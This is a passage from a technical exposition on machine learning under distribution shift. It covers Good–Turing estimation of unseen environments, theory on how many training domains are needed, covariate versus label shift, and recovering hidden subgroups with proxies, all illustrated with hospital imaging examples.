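where $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment and $\psi^e$ can be estimated from inputs without labels. Suppose that, among patients with a certain kind of film, a blood marker averages 8 in those with pneumonia and 2 in those without, at every hospital. If the marker averages 5 among such patients at a new hospital, half of them must have pneumonia, since $(5-2)/(8-2)=0.5$. Nobody needs a diagnosis from the new hospital to calculate this, and the share may differ from that at every recorded hospital. But the averages of 8 and 2 must still hold there.

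Invariance also does not identify the underlying causes. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) suppose that hidden variables $Z$ cause the label $Y$ and that the learner sees only a transformed version of them, $X=g(Z)$, as a camera sees only an image of objects. Even if the environments include interventions of every strength on all the hidden variables, only the complete predictor from $X$ to $Y$ is unique. The hidden variables can be recoded in any reversible way without changing the predictions, because the last step of the predictor can undo the recoding. Infinitely many nonlinear recodings remain possible even if the label is assumed to depend linearly on $Z$.

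Bing and colleagues note that this is no problem for someone who wants only robust predictions. But someone who wants to know which hidden cause changed between two hospitals will get different answers from different recodings.

### Environments that nobody has recorded

All these guarantees hold only if the variation among recorded environments covers the variation in future ones, in the respects that matter to the method. Suppose all the recorded hospitals follow one national guideline on dosing. Then $\mu_e$ is the same at each of them, and the dose can appear invariant until the model is used in a country with a different guideline. Data from more hospitals in the first country would make the estimate of $\mu_e$ more precise without exposing the problem.

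The relation between bacteria and illness could change too. A new strain might make patients much sicker at the same bacterial count. The existing records are the same whether or not such a strain will appear, so by the two-worlds argument no method can use them to determine whether it will. ICP and IRM exclude this case by assumption, since they require the label's mechanism to stay fixed. Goddard and Xiang allow some changes of this kind, but only those that leave $\rho_y$ unchanged.

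Recorded environments can refute a claim of invariance but cannot establish it for environments outside the record. If a feature has had the same relation to the label at fifty hospitals, it may well have that relation at the next one. But that inference requires a reason to think the next hospital resembles the fifty, for instance that all fifty-one were drawn at random from the same population.

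## What can be said about environments that are rare or never seen?

If each hospital is treated as an environment, fifty hospitals drawn at random from a population are evidence about the next one drawn. A sample of fifty often misses rare environments. More draws will eventually include them, but sampling can't reveal an environment that has zero probability of being drawn.

### Rare and unseen environments

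Suppose 1% of patients come from a clinic with an unusual scanner. A random sample of 100 patients misses the clinic with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The sample would need about 300 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the clinic.

From one patient, the builders can learn that the clinic exists but very little about how well a model works there. With ten patients and a true error rate near one half, the estimated error rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 16 percentage points. To reduce this to 3 points, they need about 280 of the clinic's patients, which requires a random sample of about 28,000. This is an estimation problem, and the builders can solve it more cheaply by collecting films at the clinic.

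They can only do that if the records include the clinic. If the subgroup is latent, we may know that it makes up 1% of patients but not who belongs to it. Then, if the model's overall error rate is 5%, its error rate in the subgroup could be anything from 0% to 100%, even with unlimited data. The error rate among everyone else would only have to be 5.1% in the first case and 4.0% in the second. A rare latent environment is thus a problem of identification, and if someone finds a way to label it, as the radiologist did by labelling chest drains by hand in the pneumothorax films, the problem of estimation remains.

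By the two-worlds argument, an environment that is absent from the source is a problem of identification from the start.

The chance of seeing a rare environment also depends on how many environments are sampled. Zech and colleagues had 158,323 chest X-rays, but from only three hospital systems. If 1% of hospital systems follow some unusual protocol, a random sample of three will miss it 97% of the time, however many X-rays each system supplies.

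### How often will a new environment turn up?

During the Second World War, Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability of things that nobody has seen. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount that German naval operators chose part of their Enigma key by picking an entry from a book of three-letter sequences. They tended to pick the same entries repeatedly, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the next entry was to be one he had already seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

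The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next draw will be something new as the share of the sample made up of things seen exactly once. Suppose a clinic receives one film from each of 200 patients, marked with the model of scanner that took it, and 12 scanner models appear exactly once. The method then estimates that 12/200, or 6%, of future films will come from scanner models not in the data.

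To see why this works, remove one film from the sample and ask whether its scanner would be new to someone who had only the other 199. It would be new exactly when the scanner appears once in the full sample. Averaging over all 200 films gives 12/200. In symbols, let $p_e$ be the probability of environment $e$, $M$ the total probability of all the environments missing from a sample of $n$ draws, and $G$ the Good–Turing estimate. Then

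$$\mathbb E[M]=\sum_e p_e(1-p_e)^n,\qquad \mathbb E[G]=\sum_e p_e(1-p_e)^{n-1}.$$

The estimate is too high on average, by at most $1/n$, because it measures novelty against $n-1$ draws instead of $n$.

This requires independent draws from one distribution, but no knowledge of that distribution or of how many environments exist. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate is about $0.61/n$. For 200 films, that is a typical error of 5.5 percentage points, and no other method can guarantee less than 3.5. McAllester and Schapire also prove an upper limit on the missing probability at any chosen confidence level. The limit is loose for small samples. At 95% confidence, it is about 65 points above the estimate for 200 films and 9 points above it for 10,000.

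Small probabilities are harder to estimate accurately in relative terms. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing probability is consistent in relative terms without assumptions about the distribution. Good–Turing can show that new scanners are uncommon, but it may not distinguish a rate of one film in a thousand from one in ten thousand. If no scanner appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but unseen scanners could still exist.

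The result also depends on what counts as the same environment. If every hospital counts as its own environment, each one appears once in a list of fifty different hospitals, and the estimate is 100%. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method to such cases by using a distance, so that a hospital counts as new only if it is far enough from all the recorded ones. Whoever uses the method has to choose the distance, which should reflect the differences that affect the model.

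Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how much such choices matter. They measure the share of probability in states with fewer than some minimum number of examples. In 1,533 recordings from wearable motion sensors, they found 14 states when they divided the recordings by activity alone, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions divided by diagnosis code, and they treat this as a replication. But a fine enough division will produce a high figure for almost any dataset, so the agreement is weak evidence of a general pattern. They also calculated these results from the observed frequencies, which leave out states that never appeared.

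### What happens in the new environments

The Good–Turing estimate uses only the names of the scanners. It would still be 6% if the model misread every film from a new scanner, or if it read them all perfectly. Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into two parts,

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-B)\,A_{\text{covered}}+B\,A_{\text{blind}},$$

where $B$ is the probability of the poorly covered states. They call this a ceiling on accuracy, but it limits accuracy only if we also know something about $A_{\text{blind}}$. If $B$ is 6% and the model is right 90% of the time on familiar scanners, its overall accuracy is somewhere between 84.6% and 90.6%.

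This range is narrow because new scanners are rare, and it may be enough for someone interested in overall accuracy. But the accuracy for patients whose films come from a new scanner could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

Scanners that appear once are more useful if their films have diagnoses. In *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) study a classifier that combines a basic rule with a memorised list of the training cases the rule gets wrong, so its training error is zero. Its true error is the probability that a new case is both absent from the training data and misclassified by the basic rule. They estimate this probability as the share of the sample made up of cases that appear exactly once and that the basic rule gets wrong. If the basic rule comes from a class of VC dimension $d$, the estimate's mean squared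 error is at most of order $d\log(n/d)/n$.

The same idea works for scanners if we leave out each scanner in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out. With 12 scanners, this gives a rough estimate of average performance across the scanners that might turn up. The estimate assumes that new scanners arrive in the same way as the old ones did, and we can't use it to predict performance on any particular new scanner.

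### Environments as random draws

Theories of learning across environments usually make this assumption explicit. They suppose that environments $P_1,\dots,P_k$ are drawn independently from a probability distribution over environments, that examples are then drawn from each, and that future environments come from the same distribution. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) calls the distribution over environments the meta-distribution.

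Each environment then counts as a single example would in ordinary statistics, so the relevant sample size is the number of environments. For example, if a rule fixed in advance does well at all of fifty randomly drawn hospitals, then with 95% confidence it does badly at no more than 5.8% of the hospitals in the population. A rule that did badly at more of them would do well at all fifty less than 5% of the time.

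But the builders normally choose the rule after seeing the data, and among enough rules, one may do well at all fifty hospitals by luck. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, work out how many environments are enough in that case. ("Domain" is another word for environment.) They call a rule bad in an environment if its error there exceeds a threshold τ, and they want the probability of drawing an environment where the rule is bad to be at most γ:

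$$\Pr_{D\sim\mathcal P}\big[\operatorname{err}_D(h)>\tau\big]\le\gamma.$$

This is a stricter goal than a low average error. A rule with an average error of 25% might be perfect in three quarters of environments and wrong every time in the rest.

Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that some rule in the hypothesis class has an error below τ by at least α in every environment. They assume nothing else about how environments are related. The number of environments needed then depends on the domain shattering dimension. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some rule has an error below τ − α in every environment in one part and above τ in every environment in the other. To shatter two hospitals, for example, the class needs a rule that is good at both, one good only at the first, one good only at the second, and one bad at both. The dimension, $G$, is the size of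 the largest set the class can shatter.

If $G$ is large, a rule's success in some environments implies little about its success in the others. $G$ is at most 1 if the environments are so similar that each rule has nearly the same error in all of them.

The learner picks the rule whose error in its worst recorded environment is lowest. Ordinary training on pooled data can fail here. Given one rule with an error of 30% everywhere and another with 0% in half the environments and 50% in the other half, ERM picks the second, because its average is 25%. With τ at 40%, that rule is bad half the time. For the worst-environment learner, with probability at least 1 − δ,

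$$\gamma = O\!\left(\frac{G\log^2 k+\log(1/\delta)}{k}\right).$$

The proof uses a hypothetical draw of twice as many environments, with a randomly chosen half used for training. If a rule is good throughout the training half but bad in more than a share γ/2 of the other half, all its bad environments must have landed in that other half. The probability of this is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^k$. For γ = 20% and 100 training environments, this bound is 0.6%. The proof then multiplies the bound by the number of rules that behave differently on the environments drawn, which $G$ limits.

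For a class of VC dimension $d$, the domain shattering dimension is at most $O(d\log(1/\alpha))$, and some classes reach this bound. Halving the margin $\alpha$ raises the bound by only an amount proportional to $d$. So every class that can be learned from a single distribution can also be learned across environments, however strange, if the environments are drawn at random and a single rule does well in all of them.

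The guarantee assumes that some rule works at every hospital, which no one can confirm from the recorded hospitals alone. Dwork, Hu and Shao say that $G$ is generally hard to compute, so it is hard to know whether fifty hospitals are enough. The guarantee also covers only most environments. With γ at 5%, the learned rule could fail at every rural hospital if these make up 4% of the population. Protecting environments with a total probability of 1% requires on the order of $100\,G$ recorded environments, ignoring logarithmic factors. A lower bound, for a slightly larger family of environments and a slightly stricter error threshold, shows that this dependence on $G$ and γ is nearly the best possible.

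### How many environments do researchers have?

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, reach a more pessimistic result for a different goal. They compare a learned rule's average error over all environments with that of the best possible rule, and they give the learner unlimited examples from each of its $k$ training environments. In the worst case, the excess error is still at least of order

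$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{k}},$$

where $m$ is the number of possible inputs. Halving the excess error can therefore take four times as many environments.

In this construction, each input's label is drawn anew in each environment, like the toss of a biased coin. The best single rule gives each input the label it has in most environments. Even unlimited data from one environment, such as a hospital, show only one toss per input. If a certain kind of X-ray indicates pneumonia at 55% of hospitals, a majority vote needs about 270 hospitals to have a 95% chance of finding the more common label.

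This is consistent with Dwork, Hu and Shao, because the number of environments needed depends heavily on whether a universally good rule exists. When the coins are nearly fair, no such rule exists, since every rule is wrong about almost half the inputs in a typical environment.

Common test collections contain few environments. Wang and colleagues count at most six in each dataset of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection. In WILDS, seven of the ten datasets have fewer than 350, and the tissue-slide dataset has five. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of specialised methods to beat ERM to this shortage. Their theorem supports this explanation only indirectly, because it requires at least as many environments as the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, and a neural network trained on six environments does not meet that condition.

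They also trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST with more environments. Each training environment had its own randomly chosen relation between colour and label. In the test environment, colour was unrelated to the label, and a rule based on shape alone could be at most 75% accurate.

| Training environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% |
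| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

More environments clearly helped, which is unsurprising given the design. The random relations between colour and label average out to none, so with many environments the pooled training data resemble the test environment. ERM then learns to ignore colour without any special method. The experiment does not show what would happen in a test environment outside the range of the training ones.

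### When future environments are not random draws

The most serious objection to the meta-distribution is that hospitals don't join datasets at random. They join because they have research staff, digital archives and money. A rural clinic without these has zero probability under the distribution that produced the fifty hospitals' records. Results that assume random draws therefore apply only to the kind of hospital that joins datasets.

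Hospitals are not independent of one another either, because they buy scanners from the same few manufacturers and follow the same guidelines. If the fifty hospitals belong to five networks, and all members of a network work alike, the fifty successes count as only five independent ones. The 95% upper limit on the share of bad networks is then 45%, compared with 5.8% for bad hospitals if all fifty were independent.

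New environments can also appear after the data is collected. No sample of hospitals from 2018 included a ward for COVID-19 patients. If the meta-distribution is defined to include possible future hospitals as well as existing ones, the recorded hospitals are no longer a random sample from it. Turing's estimate would likewise have been useless on the day the German navy issued a new book.

The two-worlds argument also applies to meta-distributions, because the records are the same whether future hospitals come from the same meta-distribution as the recorded ones or from a different one. Treating environments as random draws replaces an assumption about how two hospitals are related with one about how two populations of hospitals are related.

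The assumption is still useful when someone makes it true. For example, a health ministry could pick fifty hospitals at random from its national register, including rural ones, and pay for the data collection. If the rule was fixed in advance, the 5.8% limit would hold for hospitals on that register at that time. It would not extend to another country or to hospitals that later change their equipment.

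### Learning without any assumed link to the target

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) ask what can still be said without assuming anything about how the target is related to the sources. An adversary may choose the target and all the sources. They assume only that some rule in the class has an error of at most α at every source, and this rule may fail at the target.

Since a low target error is then impossible to promise, they set a relative goal. Each source eliminates the rules whose error there is above a threshold β, which is larger than α. The rules that no source eliminates form the benchmark set $\mathcal F_{\mathcal D}(\beta)$. The learned rule $\hat f$ must satisfy

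$$\operatorname{err}_{D'}(\hat f)\ \le\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F_{\mathcal D}(\beta)}\operatorname{err}_{D'}(f)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every target } D'.$$

It must do about as well as the worst survivor, because the sources give no reason to prefer one survivor to another.

Suppose one rule for detecting a collapsed lung looks at the lung and has an error of 10% everywhere. Another looks for a chest drain and has an error of 5% at all the recorded hospitals, which use drains in the same way. If β is 15%, both rules remain candidates. The drain rule might have an error of 50% at a clinic that has no drains, so the guarantee allows the learned rule an error of 50% there. Data from a thousand more hospitals that use drains in the same way would not improve the guarantee. A single recorded hospital where the drain rule has an error above 15% would eliminate that rule and lower the maximum error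 allowed at the clinic to 10% plus ε.

The guarantee therefore provides no useful assurance when the source environments are too alike to eliminate the rules that fail at the target. As with the invariance methods, its usefulness depends on how those environments differ.

Meeting the goal can take a lot of data. With $k$ sources and a class of VC dimension $d$, the number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

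$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

The number of examples needed grows with $kd$ because each bad rule might fail at only one source, so the learner needs enough examples from every source to eliminate the rules that fail only there. By comparison, finding a rule that does well at $k$ given sources takes a number of examples that grows only with $k+d$.

The requirement falls if the benchmark set also includes rules that fail at up to a share γ of the sources. The factor $k$ then becomes $1/\gamma$, so the requirement grows with $d/\gamma$ regardless of the number of sources. With 1,000 sources and γ = 1%, it is ten times smaller. A rule outside this larger set fails at more than 1% of the sources, so the learner can detect it by sampling sources at random instead of examining them all.

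This saving weakens the guarantee for rare environments. If ten of the 1,000 sources are rural clinics, a rule that fails at all ten is now kept, so the guarantee does not rule out failure at a new rural clinic. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu suggest the larger set for cases where some sources may be anomalous. The data cannot determine whether the ten clinics are anomalies or the best available evidence about the target.

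In the worst case, a few labelled examples from the target do not reduce the number of source examples needed. They help only once there are about $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ of them, which is enough to learn from the target alone. For $d=10$ and ε = δ = 0.05, that is on the order of 5,000 target examples. Easier problems may benefit from far fewer.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that if the sources are random draws, every rule in the larger benchmark set does well in most new environments. The share of environments where a given rule does badly is not much above γ once $k$ is large compared with the domain shattering dimension. The total number of labelled examples no longer has to grow with $k$, but the number of environments still has to be as large as before.

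Without random draws, the builders cannot tell from the sources whether their guarantee is empty. Unlabelled films from the target can sometimes show that it is weak. If two surviving rules disagree on half of those films, their error rates on the films add up to at least 50%, so at least one rule has an error rate of at least 25%. Agreement is less informative, because all the surviving rules may be wrong about the same films.

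## What becomes predictable if part of the distribution is assumed fixed?

A joint distribution factorises as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. Under covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same between source and target, while under label shift, $p(x\mid y)$ does. Under either assumption, and a few milder conditions, labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine the whole target distribution.

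### Reweighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, $q(x,y)=q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, where $p$ belongs to the source and $q$ to the target. The target risk of a rule $f$ is then

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_{x,y}q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The last expression is an average over source examples, each weighted by $q(x)/p(x)$, and includes no labelled target examples. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed training with these weights in 2000. The division requires $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$, so the source must cover every target input.

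Since $p(y\mid x)$ is fixed, so is the best prediction for any single input. The weights matter for estimating a model's error rate on the target. They also matter for training a model too simple to fit $p(y\mid x)$ everywhere, since it should fit best where the target inputs are. If an input is a hundred times as common in the target as in the source, each source example of it gets a weight of 100, so the estimate may depend on a handful of examples.

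### Label frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, $q(x,y)=q(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the same derivation gives each source example the weight $w(y)=q(y)/p(y)$. This weight is harder to estimate because the target labels are unobserved. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the target label frequencies from the outputs of an existing classifier.

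Suppose a model learned to detect pneumonia in August, when 0.1% of patients had it, and in January it flags 5% of patients. Since the model hasn't changed, the patient population must have changed. The true rate may well be above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to classify uncertain cases as healthy.

Let $\hat y=f(x)$ be the classifier's output. It depends on the true label only through the input, so if $p(x\mid y)$ is fixed, $p(\hat y\mid y)$ is fixed too. Adding up over the possible labels gives

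$$q(\hat y)=\sum_y p(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y)=\sum_y p(\hat y,y)\,w(y).$$

With $k$ labels, this is a system of $k$ linear equations in $k$ unknowns. We get the left side by running the classifier on unlabelled target inputs. We estimate the classifier's confusion matrix $C$, whose entries are $p(\hat y,y)$, from labelled source data. If $\mu$ is the vector of the classifier's output frequencies on the target, the solution is $w=C^{-1}\mu$.

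Besides label shift, this requires that every label in the target also occur in the source and that $C$ be invertible. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as its outputs distinguish the labels statistically. Lipton and colleagues then set any negative weight estimates to zero, since a negative weight would reward mistakes, and retrain the model with the resulting weights. Epidemiologists had published the same estimator for screening tests in 1966.

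A poor classifier makes the estimate noisy. In the bound that Lipton and colleagues prove, the squared error of the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to the sample sizes, but grows with $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how close $C$ is to being non-invertible. For a test with two outcomes, the estimated share of ill patients is

$$\frac{\text{share who test positive}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}}.$$

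Suppose 80% of 1,000 target patients are ill. If a test is known to be positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, we can estimate the share who are ill from its results with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If those rates were 55% and 50% instead, the standard error would be more than 30 points.

### One data set, two answers

Now suppose that half of the source patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so it is right for 80% of source patients. In the target, 78% of patients test positive, and nobody knows who is ill.

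If label shift holds, the share of ill patients $\pi$ satisfies $0.9\,\pi+0.3\,(1-\pi)=0.78$, so $\pi=0.8$. If covariate shift holds, the chance of illness given the test result stays the same as in the source, at 0.45/0.60 = 75% after a positive test and 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% after a negative one. The share of ill patients is then 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 61.25%.

| Patients | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
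|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 45% | 72% | 58.5% |
| Ill, test negative | 5% | 8% | 2.75% |
| Healthy, test positive | 15% | 6% | 19.5% |
| Healthy, test negative | 35% | 14% | 19.25% |
| All ill patients | 50% | 80% | 61.25% |
| Accuracy of the test | 80% | 86% | 77.75% |

Both target columns follow from the same source column and have 78% positive tests. One assumption implies that the test is more accurate in the new hospital, and the other that it is less accurate. Data from more patients would make both answers more precise but would not help choose between them.

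The best decision can also depend on which kind of shift is assumed. If 84% of target patients tested positive, label shift would imply that 90% of target patients are ill, and that a patient with a negative test is still more likely to be ill than not (0.09/0.16, or 56%). Under covariate shift, the probability of illness after a negative test would stay at 12.5%.

Garg and colleagues find the same conflict in a more general example, where the input is a number, each of two labels has its own bell curve, and the source and the target mix the curves in different proportions. (They state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong, because a suitably placed threshold makes them equal.)

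Knowing how the patients came to differ can show which assumption to make. During an epidemic more people are ill, but the disease affects the test as before, so label shift is plausible. Covariate shift would be plausible if other clinics had already run the test and referred patients based only on the result. In this example, they would have to refer patients with a positive test about 2.4 times as often as those with a negative one. Lipton and colleagues cite a related rule of thumb that covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes, while label shift suits predicting causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms.

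### When hidden subgroups change in frequency

Often neither assumption is right. Suppose patients with poor access to care tend to have different films from other patients, and also have a different rate of illness from other patients whose films look the same. If their share of the population changes, $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(x\mid y)$ will normally both change. Lipton and colleagues warn that neither assumption holds when unobserved variables affect both the input and the label.

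Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assume latent subgroup shift instead, so only the frequency of each subgroup $u$ changes. The target prediction then follows in three steps:

1. Split the prediction by subgroup: $q(y\mid x)=\sum_u q(y\mid x,u)\,q(u\mid x)$.
2. Replace $q(y\mid x,u)$ by $p(y\mid x,u)$, because nothing changes within a subgroup.
3. Apply Bayes's rule twice, using $q(x\mid u)=p(x\mid u)$:

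$$q(u\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid u)\,q(u)}{q(x)}=p(u\mid x)\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The last fraction is the same for every subgroup and label, so it only rescales the answer. This leaves

$$q(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \sum_u p(y\mid x,u)\,p(u\mid x)\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)},$$

where the probabilities of all labels must add up to 1.

Covariate shift is the special case in which the label does not depend on the subgroup once the input is known, so the sum reduces to $p(y\mid x)$. Label shift is the case in which the subgroup is the label, so the formula becomes $q(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,q(y)/p(y)$.

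For an example with a real subgroup, suppose that two subgroups are equally common in the source, and that the probability of illness is 0.9 in subgroup 1 and 0.2 in subgroup 2, whatever the film looks like. A certain type of film is equally common in both subgroups, so $p(u\mid x)=0.5$. The source prediction for this film is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. In the target, subgroup 1 makes up 20% of patients and subgroup 2 makes up 80%. The weights $q(u)/p(u)$ are 0.4 and 1.6, and the prediction becomes

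$$0.9\times0.5\times0.4+0.2\times0.5\times1.6=0.34.$$

If every film were of this type, the films would be the same in source and target, and nobody could detect the change from them. Other types of film have to reveal it. Let there be three types, with the film just described as type B:

| Film type | Share in subgroup 1 | Share in subgroup 2 | Share in source | Share in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
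| A | 60% | 20% | 40% | 28% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 40% | 52% |

If the source data record the subgroups, the target's subgroup frequencies can be calculated with the same kind of equation as in the medical test example. Type A makes up 28% of target films, so the frequency $q$ of subgroup 1 satisfies $0.6\,q+0.2\,(1-q)=0.28$, which gives $q=0.2$. The prediction for type B has to fall from 0.55 to 0.34 even though type B is exactly as common as before, because the frequencies of the other films imply that the population has changed.

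The true rate of illness in the target is 34%, but assuming covariate shift gives 50.8% from the same films, and assuming label shift gives 12.6%. The true shift and both assumed shifts reproduce the target's film counts exactly. Assuming covariate shift still gives the right prediction for any film whose illness rate is the same in both subgroups. This is one exception to the claim by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that the two standard corrections always leave an error when hidden subgroups shift.

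It may be realistic to record subgroups only in the source when they are sensitive categories, such as demographic ones, that people will report for a study but a working system doesn't collect. Adapting to another hospital then requires only new film counts, without retraining the source models.

### Recovering subgroups from a concept and a proxy

When even the source data don't record the subgroups, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use two additional variables. A *concept* $C$ is a summary that carries all of the input's influence on the label within a subgroup. If the input is a patient's raw health records, the concept might be a physician's note on the presence and spread of an infection. A *proxy* $W$ is a noisy indicator of the subgroup that is related to the other variables only through the subgroup. They suggest a patient's region as a proxy for income. The source data must include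 the input, label, concept and proxy, but the target data need only include inputs.

The method adapts a technique that Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl published in 2014. It relies on the fact that, among patients with the same concept value, the film, the label and the proxy are related only through the subgroup. In the film example, let everyone have the same concept value $c$, let $x$ be the event that the film is of type A, and let $y$ be illness. The proxy $w$ is living in a certain district, which is true of 80% of subgroup 1 and 30% of subgroup 2. An observer who knows none of these subgroup rates can still count how often the events occur together, and arrange the frequencies in two matrices:

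$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&p(w\mid c)\\p(x\mid c)&p(x,w\mid c)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.55\\0.40&0.27\end{pmatrix},$$

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}p(y\mid c)&p(y,w\mid c)\\p(y,x\mid c)&p(y,x,w\mid c)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.55&0.39\\0.29&0.222\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry is a sum over the two subgroups, and in each subgroup the probabilities multiply. The matrices therefore factorise as $A=R^\top MS$ and $B=R^\top M\Lambda S$. $R$ contains the film rates in each subgroup, $M$ the sizes of the subgroups, $S$ the proxy rates, and $\Lambda$ the illness rates. The two products differ only in $\Lambda$, so most of the unknowns cancel:

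$$A^{-1}B=S^{-1}\Lambda S=\begin{pmatrix}-0.22&-0.336\\1.4&1.32\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is an eigendecomposition. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain vectors without changing their direction. Here they are the solutions of $\lambda^2-1.1\lambda+0.18=0$, 0.9 and 0.2, which are the illness rates in the two hidden subgroups. The corresponding row vectors, scaled to start with 1, are (1, 0.8) and (1, 0.3), and their second entries are the proxy rates.

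The rest is a series of linear equations:

1. Find how likely each subgroup is for each film. In the source, 67.5% of patients with type A films live in the district, so the share from subgroup 1 is (0.675 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 75%.
2. Find the subgroup frequencies in the target from the film counts, as before.
3. Find the illness rate for each film and subgroup from how illness varies with the proxy among patients with the same film.
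4. Put the results into the formula for $q(y\mid x)$.

The calculation doesn't reveal which subgroup is which. We learn that one subgroup has an illness rate of 0.9, but not that its members have poor access to care. Not knowing this doesn't affect the prediction, because a sum over subgroups is the same in any order.

### What the recovery assumes

The identification result for discrete data needs all of the following:

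- **Only the subgroup frequencies change.** Inputs, concepts, labels and proxies keep the same joint distribution within each subgroup.
- **The proxy is connected to the other variables only through the subgroup.** If the district also affected the quality of the films, the factorisation would fail.
- **The concept carries the whole influence of the input on the label within a subgroup.** A physician's note that left out a relevant detail of the film would violate this.
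- **The causal diagram accounts for every independence in the data.** No two effects may cancel out by coincidence.
- **The subgroups are discrete, and there are no more of them than there are values of the input or of the proxy.** The algorithm also has to know how many there are.
- **Every subgroup in the target also occurs in the source.** Otherwise the ratio $q(u)/p(u)$ has a zero in its denominator, and the source data contain no information about that subgroup's labels.
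- **The film and proxy rates differ enough between subgroups for the matrices to be invertible.** If 50% of both subgroups lived in the district, $A$ would have no inverse.
- **For a given concept value, no two subgroups have the same label probability.** If both illness rates were 0.9, $A^{-1}B$ would be 0.9 times the identity matrix. Every vector would then be an eigenvector, and the proxy rates would be lost.

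For continuous inputs and proxies, conditions on the linear independence of their distributions replace the requirement on the number of values. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also explain why they can't drop the concept or the proxy, or let the input affect the label directly: each change breaks a step of their proof. They don't prove that every method needs both the concept and the proxy.

The estimates are unstable when the data nearly violate the rank conditions. If sampling error raised the 0.27 entry in $A$ to 0.28 and left the other entries unchanged, the recovered illness rates would be 0.83 and 0.18 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. This is an estimation problem, and larger samples reduce it.

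### How well the recovery works in simulations

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, with 10,000 examples per data set. One of two subgroups made up 10% of the source and 90% of the target, and the proxy was noisy. With inputs sorted into two categories, the source model's predicted probabilities had a typical error of 0.194 in the target. The eigendecomposition reduced this to 0.056.

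Estimating frequencies this way becomes impractical when inputs have many dimensions, so for continuous inputs the team also trained an autoencoder, a neural network that infers a hidden subgroup for each example and reconstructs the example from it. In the structured version, separate parts of the network reconstruct the input, concept, label and proxy, following the assumed causal diagram.

| Method | AUC in the target |
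|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the source | 0.686 |
| Covariate-shift weights | 0.327 |
| Label-shift weights, with the true label frequencies | 0.685 |
| Label-shift weights, estimated as by Lipton and colleagues | 0.679 |
| Autoencoder without the causal structure | 0.673 |
| Autoencoder with the causal structure | 0.813 |
| Subgroup formula, with subgroups recorded in the source | 0.917 |
| Training on labelled target data | 0.919 |

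With recorded subgroups, the formula did nearly as well as labelled target data. The structured autoencoder closed a little over half of the gap, while the same kind of network without that structure closed none of it, so the improvement depends on the network's built-in assumptions. Covariate-shift weighting did worse than guessing. The continuous version of the eigendecomposition did worse than the unadapted source model with a proxy this noisy, but it helped with better proxies.

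The team chose the simulation's settings so that ordinary training would fail and the subgroup formula would succeed. They also generated the data to satisfy the assumptions. The results therefore concern estimation and don't measure how often real hospitals differ in this way.

### Predicting without recovering the subgroups

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, a group that overlaps with Alabdulmohsin's, avoid the subgroups altogether. They look for a bridge function $h(w,c)$, which links the proxy to the label:

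$$\mathbb E_p[Y\mid c,x]=\sum_w h(w,c)\,p(w\mid c,x).$$

The same function works in the target, because it depends only on relations that stay fixed within subgroups. The target prediction is then the average of $h$ over the target's own proxies and concepts:

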